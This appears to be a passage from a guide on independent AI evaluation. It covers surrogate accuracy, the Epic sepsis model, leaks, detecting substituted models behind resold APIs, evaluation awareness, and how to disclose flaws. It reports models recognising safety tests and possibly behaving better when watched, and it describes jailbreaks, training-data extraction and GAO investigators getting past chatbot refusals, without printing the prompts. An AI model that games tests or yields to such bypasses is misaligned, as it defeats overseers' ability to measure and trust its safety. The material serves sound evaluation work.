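A surrogate can agree closely with the original system overall and still create a large false gap between groups. Suppose it makes 90 mistakes among 2,000 people, which is 95.5% agreement. With two groups of 1,000, those mistakes could create a false gap of up to nine points. If group B had only 200 people and the surrogate wrongly flagged 90 of them, the false gap would be 45 points. A surrogate can therefore mislead most about small minorities. Errors in the opposite direction could hide a real gap.

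The evaluator can guard against this by comparing the surrogate with some of the system's real decisions, separately for each group, and counting both kinds of mistake. The sample has to be fairly large. In group B, the surrogate flags a net five too many people per hundred. With 100 real decisions, the 95% margin of error on that figure would be about five points, so the evaluator could easily miss the problem. With 1,000, it would be about 1.6 points.

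### Epic's sepsis model

Hospital researchers often don't need a surrogate, because their hospital already has the system's outputs. Epic, which sells electronic records software, supplies hundreds of American hospitals with a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

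Wong and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At one alert threshold, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had it.

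Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. This is a fair objection to the count of false alarms, but it doesn't explain the low AUC, which takes every threshold into account.

More likely, the two sides were counting different things. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The Michigan result is therefore good evidence that the model did poorly at what this hospital needed, but it isn't evidence that Epic invented its figures.

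Other hospitals got similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 people and found an AUC of 0.65. Almost none of the variation between sites was due to chance, so a hospital can't assume that the average applies to it.

Epic has since released a second version. A study published in February 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, though most alerts were still false alarms. Even this improvement depends on how performance is measured. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reported an AUC of 0.86 for whole hospital stays but 0.62 for individual predictions. The model updates its score repeatedly during a stay, so one high score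 can make the stay count as a success even if most of the earlier scores were uninformative. An advertised figure and a measured one are comparable only if both use the same patients, definition and unit.

### Leaked material from frontier developers

Developers of the most advanced models run some systems only internally, so leaks may be the only evidence about those systems that evaluators can get without the developers' agreement. How far an evaluator can rely on a leak depends mainly on the kind of material leaked.

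| Leaked material | What it can support | What it can't support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Internal rules | What the developer approved or wanted | How often the model follows the rules |
| Conversations | The system gave these answers at least once | How often it gives them |
| Internal test results | What the developer had been told, and when | Whether the tests were sound |

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. A tester posing as a teenager could have shown that a chatbot flirted with children, but not that Meta had approved this in writing. The document could not show how many children had such conversations. Leaked documents and testing work well together because a leaked rule gives testers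 a specific behaviour to look for.

Sometimes the leak comes from the model itself. In late 2025 Richard Weiss, an independent researcher, got Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to produce a long text about the character and values Anthropic wanted it to have. A model can invent such a text, so Weiss repeated the process and looked for passages that recurred. This is a weak check because a model may give the same false answer every time. Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the text was based on a real document used in training and said that the extracted versions were mostly faithful.

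Conversations are easier to fake, because any good language model can write thousands of plausible ones. The best check is to find the users, who may still have the originals in their account history. Selection bias is also harder to rule out than it was with PredPol. Suppose an employee leaks 10,000 conversations and 300 contain dangerous medical advice. If the employee picked them at random, the rate of dangerous advice among all conversations is probably between 2.7% and 3.3%. If the employee found them by searching for the word "overdose", the 3% applies only to conversations containing that word, and the overall rate could be a hundred times lower. Conversations that users have made public are also a skewed sample, because people tend to share the strange ones.

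### METR's calculation from OpenAI's loss record

Developers also publish some internal data voluntarily, and outsiders can use it to estimate things they have no way to test. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released figures on its models' pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

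L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(next token).

Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads, N is the number of tokens in the test, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss, also called log-perplexity, means better prediction.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI had measured 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on the same private sample of its own code. METR fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and about 0.156 a year after it. The ratio of these rates, about 7.1, is the source of the widely repeated statement that loss is falling seven times faster.

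The second line covers less than a year, so the ratio is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. The early figures may also be distorted. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how it divides text into tokens. If the newer method uses fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, and the loss per token rises even if the model has not got worse. That would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was and exaggerate the later acceleration. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI keeps the code sample private. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI admits the sample is small, but he doubts that the whole pattern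 is an artefact.

Even if the sevenfold figure is exactly right, it doesn't mean OpenAI's models are improving seven times faster. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss figures leave out reinforcement learning, which developers use after pretraining to reward a model for doing tasks well. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Techkoll also reports that two broad indices of capability, one of them METR's own, show no break in early 2026.

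The calculation also doesn't show why the loss began to fall faster. One possible explanation is that AI has started to speed up AI research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, objected that METR should have included a more ordinary explanation, in which OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, fits that explanation fairly well. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

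OpenAI could help outsiders distinguish these explanations by publishing how much computing power it used to pretrain each model. If the recent models used far more computing power, scale may explain most of the drop in loss. If they reached a lower loss with similar computing power, OpenAI's methods must have improved, though outsiders would still need to know how much of the work of improving them AI had done.

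## Proving which system produced the results

A published test usually names one model, but its answers may have come from another. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 research papers. They then checked eight models at each of three services, and 11 of the 24 did not match the model advertised. A researcher who measured the safety of one of those 11 may have praised or blamed the wrong developer.

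### The layers between a model's name and its answers

Buying directly from the developer removes the reseller, but other things can still come between a model's name and the answers a tester receives.

| Layer | What can go wrong | Who is responsible | What the tester can record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | One brand name covers several models | The developer, if the label is unclear | The full version name, or that none was shown |
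| App or API | The two use different instructions and filters | The company running the one tested | Which one, and the price plan |
| Hidden system prompt | It changes the tone, length or content of answers | Whoever wrote it, which may be an app maker | The tester's own instructions, and that the rest is unknown |
| Automatic routing | The service sends some questions to a weaker model | The company running the service | The mode chosen, and any model name returned with each answer |
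| Safeguards | A filter blocks or replaces the model's answer | The company running the filter | The exact refusal, warning or error code |
| Tools | A web search brings in a false claim | The company that connected the tool, and the source of the claim | The tools switched on and the pages cited |
| Region | Users in another country get different features or rules | The company, or the law it is following | Country, language and any VPN |
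| Reseller | It sells one model under another's name | The reseller | The seller, web address and price |
| Compression | A host stores the weights less precisely to save money | Whoever compressed them | The precision stated, or that none was |
| Silent updates | Any of these changes halfway through the test | The company that made the change | The time of every answer, and fixed questions repeated daily |

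A product's developer is responsible for more than the model. If a chatbot leaves out a drug warning because its system prompt requires short answers, the developer who wrote the prompt is at fault, but another company's app built on the same model may give the warning. If a reseller serves a badly compressed copy of a model, the model's developer may have done nothing wrong.

Even a developer's own service may not run a model the way outsiders expect. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) report in *API-TAIL* that one developer's service applied a setting that discourages the model from reusing words. An evaluator who downloads the weights controls most of how the model is run, while a customer of a hosted service has to infer it. CAISI checked its own settings by reproducing the developer's scores.

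### Why asking the model doesn't work

Asking a model what it is does not reliably identify the exact version. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open-weight models about their identity 500 times each. The models usually gave only a family name and a developer. When asked about their size or compression, they were right less than 5% of the time.

A model's answer about its identity is also easy to fake. The researchers added a system prompt telling models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba that they were Meta's LLaMA, which made them much less likely to identify themselves correctly. Models sometimes contradicted the prompt, which is a useful clue, but a tester can't count on it. The model name that an API returns with each answer is no better as proof, because the service sets it.

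### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

A better method is to compare the service's answers with those of a copy the tester trusts. Two sets of answers from the same model will differ because models choose words partly at random, so the comparison has to be statistical. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, about ten times each. They measured the similarity *k* of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both had the same token. They then calculated

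MMD = average *k*(trusted, trusted) + average *k*(suspect, suspect) − 2 × average *k*(trusted, suspect).

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose two trusted answers match at 12 positions on average, two suspect answers at 14, and a trusted and a suspect answer at 10. The result is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If the mixed pairs had matched at 13 positions, the result would have been zero, which is roughly what we should expect if both groups of answers came from the same model. To check whether 6 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the result each time.

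In simulations, with false alarms held to 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected a real change about three times in four. The changes included compression and watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in the text. The test was much less likely to detect mild compression to 16 bits.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each one model offered by one company, for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's copy of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. This doesn't show that Perplexity had swapped the model, because different settings can also change the text. Each audit cost less than a dollar, and the code is public, so others can repeat it. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says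 that Together AI did not know about the work before publication.

The test is poor at detecting a service that substitutes another model only some of the time. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a large model's answers with those of a compressed copy, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one. They also found that checking for identical output doesn't work. With randomness switched off, commercial services and the researchers' own copies of the same models never produced identical output across 100 prompts, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

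### How many questions it takes to notice a drop in accuracy

Testers may hope to catch a substitute by its mistakes. Suppose a service advertises a model that answers 80% of questions correctly but secretly sends 20% of requests to a cheaper model that answers 60% correctly. Its average falls only to

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%.

To detect the drop, the tester puts *n* independent questions to the service and *n* to a trusted copy. With true accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed in each arm is approximately

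*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. For a drop from 80% to 76%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.3424 / 0.0016, or about 1,680 questions per arm. With 200 questions per arm, a tester would notice the drop only about 16% of the time.

The number of questions needed rises quickly as the service diverts fewer requests. If it diverted 10%, the tester would need about 6,500 questions per arm, but if it diverted everything, about 80 would be enough. Repeats of the same question don't count towards these totals. Even a confirmed drop doesn't prove substitution, because the service might be running the right model with more randomness or less time to reason.

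### Newer tests for partial substitution

Marking answers right or wrong discards most of the information in them. Newer audits use the specific words or numbers a model outputs, and some can detect a 20% substitution with far fewer requests.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask models for random digits or strings. Models are poor at being random, and each has its own habits. Their method, IRIS, trains a classifier on samples from known models and counts "tells", which are answers untypical of the advertised model. Suppose the advertised model gives tells 5% of the time and the substitute 65%. If a service gives them 17% of the time, the share of diverted requests is

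(17 − 5) / (65 − 5) = 20%.

When 30% of requests went to a substitute, IRIS detected it 85% of the time on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. Those figures cover only pairs of models that early samples had shown to be different enough. IRIS also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers selling the same model, because the providers compressed it differently or ran it on different software. A flag therefore doesn't show that anyone has swapped the model.

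Mei and colleagues tried to allow for these legitimate differences. A tester collects 200 answers to ordinary prompts and uses a local copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each one is. The method adjusts for the service's overall level of randomness, then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. It raises an alarm only if this count exceeds what 16 to 19 legitimate configurations would normally produce.

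The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest. They classed them using the providers' documentation and a short check, so a dishonest endpoint could have been among them. With 10% of requests diverted, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Gao and colleagues' test, calibrated in the same way, detected no substitution at that level of diversion in the settings where the researchers tried it. The new method did worst on long answers from the previous version of the same model, run on its developer's platform, which it caught at most 7% of the time. It also needs the advertised model's weights, so it can't check a service that claims to sell GPT or Claude.

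*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check whether a closed model is the one advertised. It uses five simple questions that ask the model to pick from a list, such as letters, numbers or colours. The tester asks each question 50 times and compares how often the model picks each option with the frequencies in 5,000 stored answers from the official API. The researchers tried every possible swap among 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. For the four advertised models they studied most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents per audit.

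That accuracy depends on the service using the same instructions as the official API. When the researchers kept GPT-6 Sol but gave it a persona or told it to prefer certain options, the test raised an alarm every time. So a tester can't use this method to check whether a chatbot runs the same model as the API, because the chatbot's system prompt could set off the alarm.

Cheaper checks make more mistakes. Bruckner's *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a method that identifies models from single-token answers and covers 165 models. With the full set of questions, the method wrongly rejects 7.3% of honest services and wrongly accepts 7.3% of dishonest ones (its equal error rate). With about 120 questions, the rate is 10.6%. If one service in ten were cheating, about four in ten of those that failed the full test would be honest, so a tester should confirm a failure with a different method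 before accusing anyone.

### What the reseller audit found

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and matches the answers to the closest model in a library of known models. To measure its error rates, they also tried it on six endpoints they had set up themselves, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. It wrongly flagged the advertised models 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. Gao and colleagues' test had a similar false alarm rate, 4.7%, but missed 18.7% of substitutions.

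At a false alarm rate of 3%, fewer than one of the 24 resold models should have failed by chance, so 11 failures are strong evidence that many were not what the sellers claimed. The evidence about what the sellers supplied instead is weaker. At two services, the fingerprint of "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model, but the resold model scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME, the mathematics test. The researchers also tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 3%. The fingerprint may have identified the wrong substitute, or the services may have sent hard mathematics questions to a better model.

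A correct fingerprint doesn't guarantee correct behaviour either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 84% through Google's API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the model's reasoning time to save money.

Harmfulness scores were sometimes lower and sometimes higher through resellers than through the official API. In one jailbreak test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the resellers, so testing through a reseller would have made Google's model look safer than it was. In another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through one reseller and 0.02 through the official API, which could make OpenAI's model look less safe, though both scores are very low.

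### Identifying an anonymous model

Developers sometimes release a model under a code name to try it out before the official launch. In that case there is no advertised identity to check, and the tester has to find one. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, proposes a protocol with four stages, numbered from zero:

- **Stage 0:** Use archived web pages to establish what the service declared about the model at launch, such as the longest text it accepts.
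- **Stage 1:** Compare those details with a catalogue of known models to get a shortlist.
- **Stage 2:** Send the same prompts to the anonymous model and each candidate, and compare how many tokens each service reports.
- **Stage 3:** Check behaviour, such as whether the model can handle images and what it knows about recent events.

Stage 2 works because different model families usually divide text into tokens differently. A service reports one total for the tokens in its hidden system prompt and the user's prompt. If two services divide text in the same way, the user's prompt adds the same number of tokens to both totals, so the difference between them should stay the same however long that prompt is.

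Xi tried the protocol on Ox Alpha, which appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026. Ox Alpha's text limits alone reduced a catalogue of 422 models to six. Three days after the launch, Xi's measurements pointed to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 line, and on 26 August Z.ai confirmed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash. Ox Alpha had reported 75 more tokens than GLM-5.3-Flash later did, both for a short question (102 against 27) and for a long English passage (197 against 122). Long prompts are essential because three unrelated models had also shown a nearly constant difference on short ones.

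Asking the model to identify itself would have failed here too. Users had tried about 300 times without getting a credible answer from Ox Alpha, but it readily named its maker after the announcement.

The protocol has correctly identified only one model whose identity was unknown at the time. Xi also checked ten earlier releases, but only to see whether their declared details matched the official ones. Xi kept dated measurements for Ox Alpha but did not publish a prediction before the announcement, so readers have to trust the dates. The method can't detect compression, and a dishonest service can forge token counts. In Xi's experiment, a service running a Kimi model while reporting GLM's counts passed Stage 2. Xi noticed the fraud only because the model's replies identified it as Kimi, which a more careful forger would have prevented.

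Xi treats "cannot attribute" as a proper result and reached it for a model called Aurora, whose text limit was too common to identify it. A tester who can't attribute a model can still publish findings about the code-named service, but shouldn't guess at the developer. Even when the identification is correct, the findings may not apply to the final product. Ox Alpha accepted about 1.05 million tokens and the released model 1.31 million, so the developer changed at least one thing before release.

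### Models that recognise a test

A tester can identify the system correctly and still get misleading results if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In June 2026 Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, published a study of this "evaluation awareness" in models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models. The laboratory used a well-known test from Anthropic that puts a model in a fictional situation where its goals or continued operation are under threat.

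Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that the Chinese models went from almost never recognising the test to nearly matching American ones within a few months. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80% for awareness. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60%. Both companies have since released newer models, so these figures may not describe their current ones.

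An awareness score doesn't measure how much a model's behaviour changes. Constantin writes that the models adjust their responses when they detect a test, whereas Chow writes that awareness could make gaming possible. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly noted in its reasoning that its situation was probably fictional, but a model can notice this without acting differently. Apollo's experiment with o3 is better evidence that awareness can affect behaviour, because covert actions became more common after researchers removed the model's thoughts about being tested.

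If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the error could be large. Suppose a model would do something harmful in 10% of real cases but always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 60% of tests. The tester will see harm in 0.4 × 10% = 4% of attempts. If the model recognises 80% of tests, the tester will see harm in 2% of attempts.

Testers can make a model less likely to recognise a test by basing prompts on real conversations instead of famous fictional scenarios. They can also run a more realistic and a less realistic version of the same task and publish both results. If the service shows the model's reasoning, they should count how often it mentions being tested, though a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

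### Companies that recognise a tester

A company can also spot the tester. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could compare incoming prompts with known benchmark questions, then send matches to the genuine model and all other prompts to a cheaper one. They present this as a possibility, not as something they observed. A company could also identify a tester by the name on the account, the payment card or the internet address.

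Some fingerprinting methods are easier for a reseller to spot than others. Miao and colleagues' method asks for a random choice 250 times, which few ordinary customers do, and they accept that a reseller could recognise their questions and answer them with the real model. Mei and colleagues' method should be harder to spot because it uses ordinary prompts and asks each one only once. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not contact the resellers during their audit because this might have changed how the services behaved.

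A tester can check for special treatment by sending the same unpublished prompts from an account in their organisation's name and from an ordinary customer's account. If the model failed 2 times in 100 on the first account and 15 times in 100 on the second, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. Colleagues who already have accounts can help, but the tester should check the terms first, since Anthropic forbids using several accounts to avoid detection.

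Providers could settle most of these doubts by using processors that produce a signed statement of which software and weights they are running. In a test by Cai and colleagues, this approach reduced a busy server's output by less than 3%. But the provider has to install the system and publish the statements, so a tester working without the provider's agreement can only ask it to do so.

### What a published result should record

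Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the service's web address, the claimed model version, the date of access and the price plan, and keep the raw answers. They also recommend repeating a few identity checks daily or every few thousand requests, because resellers can switch models at any time. The table extends their list to cover chatbots, with invented entries for the pharmacists' test of 200 drug combinations.

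| Minimum record | Example |
|---|---|
| Product, seller and web address | The chatbot on the developer's own website, free plan |
| Model name and version | Name as displayed; no version shown |
| Dates and times | 2–13 March, with the time saved for each answer |
| Account, country and language | Ordinary adult accounts, Britain, English |
| Instructions and settings | No custom instructions, memory off; hidden system prompt unknown |
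| Routing | "Automatic" mode; the model behind each answer unknown |
| Safeguards | A warning replaced 14 of the 2,000 answers |
| Tools | Web search on; cited pages saved |
| Compression | Unknown |
| Identity check | None possible; ten fixed questions repeated daily showed no clear change |
| Signs that the model or company recognised the test | Similar results from an association account and a member's account; the model's reasoning not visible |
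| Evidence | All prompts and answers, including refusals and errors |

If the tester used a fingerprinting method, the record should name it and give the result, the number of requests and the method's known error rates. An entry of "unknown" is acceptable, but it limits what the tester can conclude. With this record, the pharmacists can report that the chatbot on the developer's website missed certain dangers between 2 and 13 March. They can't say which version of the model missed them, or that another company's app built on the same model would miss them too.

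## Notifying the developer, naming systems and answering objections

An evaluator with a well-documented finding still has to decide whom to tell first and how much to publish. If the pharmacists' association publishes at once, patients learn quickly that a chatbot misses dangerous drug combinations, but the developer gets no chance to point out a mistake in the test beforehand. If the association tells only the developer, patients may never find out.

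### From finding to publication

The steps usually go in this order:

1. Save every prompt and answer outside the chatbot account while the test is still running. According to Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, two platforms deleted parts of GAO's chat history the day after its covert tests, and GAO could not tell whether a safeguard or an error was responsible.
2. Judge who could be hurt, both by the flaw and by an article about it. A missed drug combination endangers patients, but describing it gives an attacker very little.
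3. Notify the developer, with enough detail for its staff to find the failure and repeat it.
4. Wait for a fixed period, and tell the developer when it ends.
5. Invite a written reply to the findings. This is separate from the notification, because a security team may fix a fault without anyone at the company checking whether the planned article is accurate.
6. Redact whatever would help someone cause harm, and tell readers what kind of material is missing.
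7. Decide whether to name the system.
8. Publish the findings together with the reply.
9. Correct mistakes openly, with the date and the reason.

### Publishing at once, waiting or reporting privately

In coordinated disclosure, the evaluator tells the developer about a flaw and allows time to fix it before publishing. Researchers including Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini did this in 2023, after they found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat one word forever, eventually produced memorised passages from its training data, some with personal details. They extracted more than 10,000 passages with about $200 of queries. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later. The wait made sense because the people whose details leaked could have done nothing to protect themselves, so publishing earlier would mainly have helped attackers.

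Immediate publication makes more sense when users can protect themselves, or when many people are already exploiting the flaw. Patients who hear that a chatbot misses drug interactions can ask a pharmacist instead. Keeping quiet would have protected nobody when Grok users were already making sexualised pictures of real women and children.

Some findings should be shared in full only with the developer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how invited government testers turned a weak attack into a universal jailbreak (one that works on many kinds of forbidden request), which the company then used to improve its safeguards. Publishing the jailbreak would have made it available to everyone.

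But a finding reported privately can remain unpublished. In October 2024, about 40 researchers in a NIST programme spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Virginia and found 139 new ways to break them. NIST never published the results, reportedly because of political pressure (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*). Customers therefore could not check whether anyone had fixed the problems.

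Evaluators can avoid some of this by announcing that a flaw exists before they describe it. Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, began doing this in 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor, the product and the date its 90-day deadline expires, but no technical details. The vendor still has time to fix the flaw, and everyone can see if it misses the deadline.

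It is harder to decide how long to wait before publishing an AI flaw than a software bug. A developer can often block a particular prompt within days, but may be unable to remove the underlying weakness in 90 days or at all. The developer of an open-weight model also can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. I would be wary of automatically applying the 90-day rule used for software bugs, because a long wait is worthwhile only if the developer can use the time.

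### A standard report, and flaws that several developers share

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and more than 30 coauthors, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems. The reporter gives the system and version, the time, and the session in which the flaw appeared. The reporter then describes the flaw, the policy it violates, how severe and how common it is, and whom it affects. For a security hole, the reporter attaches a working example. For a fault that appears only some of the time, such as biased or dangerous advice, the reporter needs examples, a way to repeat the test and a statistical argument. The form includes further questions for cases in which someone has already been harmed.

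The question about how common the flaw is matters more for AI than for ordinary software. A developer who tries the pharmacists' prompt once and gets a good answer may close the case. If the association has reported that the chatbot missed the danger in three of ten attempts, the developer should expect a single try to produce a good answer 70% of the time.

The paper also covers flaws that affect several developers. These are common because developers train similar models on similar data and build products on one another's models. For example, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used small open-weight models to find strings of odd characters that made a model obey forbidden requests. The same strings worked on up to 66% of requests to Google's PaLM 2, but on only 2.1% of those to Anthropic's Claude 2. Zou and colleagues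 told the companies before publishing.

Longpre and colleagues want a coordination centre to receive one report and pass it to every affected developer, as CERT/CC does for software. Without such a centre, a researcher may tell only one company, which fixes its own product while its competitors' products remain vulnerable. However, telling more people about a flaw makes a leak more likely. If each of ten recipients independently has a 3% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. The centre should therefore give everyone the same deadline and be ready to publish early if the flaw leaks. The report should also give a separate result for each system, since the same flaw can be serious in one and trivial in another.

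### What GAO withheld

GAO named the four platforms it tested but labelled their results A to D. It published the type of attack each platform suggested and whether the platform gave a location and date, but left out the prompts and the instructions themselves. ABC News reported that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. GAO printed the companies' letters as appendices, along with its evaluation of their views. The report is dated 16 October 2026, and GAO released it on 18 November, about six months after the tests.

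Withholding the prompts and instructions was clearly right. The techniques were common, but publishing a list of those that worked, along with a bomb plan, would have saved an attacker a lot of effort. The public can understand the finding without these details.

Withholding the names is harder to justify on safety grounds. All four platforms produced a plan, so knowing which was which would give an attacker little help in choosing one. The better argument is that readers would have ranked the companies, and one test of each, on different scenarios, can't support a ranking. Customers therefore lost little that would have helped them choose a product, but they couldn't ask a particular company about its system's failure. The company whose system suspended GAO's account also got no credit for doing so.

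CCDH and CNN named all ten chatbots in their test of violent requests. Parents and employers could compare the results, and each developer had a specific finding to answer. But naming also lets one memorable answer dominate the news. According to Security Management, DeepSeek ended a conversation about rifles with "Happy (and safe) shooting!" GMA Network used that line as its headline, although no chatbot did worse overall than Perplexity.

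Evaluators should normally name a system when the test supports the claim about it. But if one system has a dangerous, unfixed flaw that its competitors lack, naming it would direct attackers to it, so the evaluator has good reason to withhold the name until a stated date.

Anonymity is also easy to lose. FedScoop reported that an unnamed company had discussed more than 300 prompts with GAO, and Brinsa reports that OpenAI's letter mentions 325 responses, so the company is probably OpenAI. This doesn't reveal which letter stands for OpenAI in the table, but it would have if GAO had printed the number of prompts for each platform. An evaluator who hides names should check the companies' replies for identifying details before publishing the replies.

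### The companies' replies to GAO

All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. They also made more specific points, reported by Mascaro in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), by Raw Story in *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) and by Brinsa.

| Company | Its reply | What the reply leaves open |
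|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose, but Anthropic could not verify GAO's findings | What it would have needed to verify them |
| Google | GAO tested earlier models | Whether the same methods work on the newer ones |
| OpenAI | Three of 325 responses fell short of its current policy | Whether the other 322 helped to complete the plan |
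| SpaceXAI, which makes Grok | GAO used a paid American account, which has a "lower risk profile" and different moderation | Why an attacker couldn't buy the same account |

OpenAI evidently had enough information to find and review the conversations, but Anthropic said it could not verify the findings. GAO may have given the companies different material, or the companies may have asked for different things. Either way, an evaluator can avoid this dispute by giving each developer the account name, the times and a full transcript of the test of its system. Sharing these details adds little danger, because the developer usually has the conversation already.

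The companies also objected that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have supplied the same material. This is a fair criticism of any claim about how much the chatbots helped. On site visits, GAO found that one plan had put roads in the wrong place and another had overlooked high walls around its targets. Readers need such details to judge what "viable" means, and the details are safe to publish without the locations.

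### Whether the safeguards "failed"

GAO wrote that its prompts triggered the safeguards and that its investigators then got around them. According to The Stochastic Parrot, GAO's Kevin Walsh said more bluntly that the safeguards had "failed" in a single test of each company.

News outlets differed in which of these descriptions they used. Raw Story's headline said the guardrails "fail", and the summary of Dille's *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (2026) said they "failed to prevent" the plans. Gliha and Freeman's *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (2026) said investigators could bypass them. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentioned the "initial safety refusals" in its headline.

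"Failed to prevent" is accurate, because a safeguard against bomb plans has failed if the user gets a bomb plan. An unqualified "guardrails fail" suggests that they never work, although the refusals may well stop people who give up sooner than GAO did. An evaluator can reduce the confusion by writing the summary sentence for reporters. Here it could have been, "All four chatbots refused at first, and in one test of each, investigators got past the refusals."

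### Apple's "Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of models that write out their reasoning before answering. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of *N* disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves.

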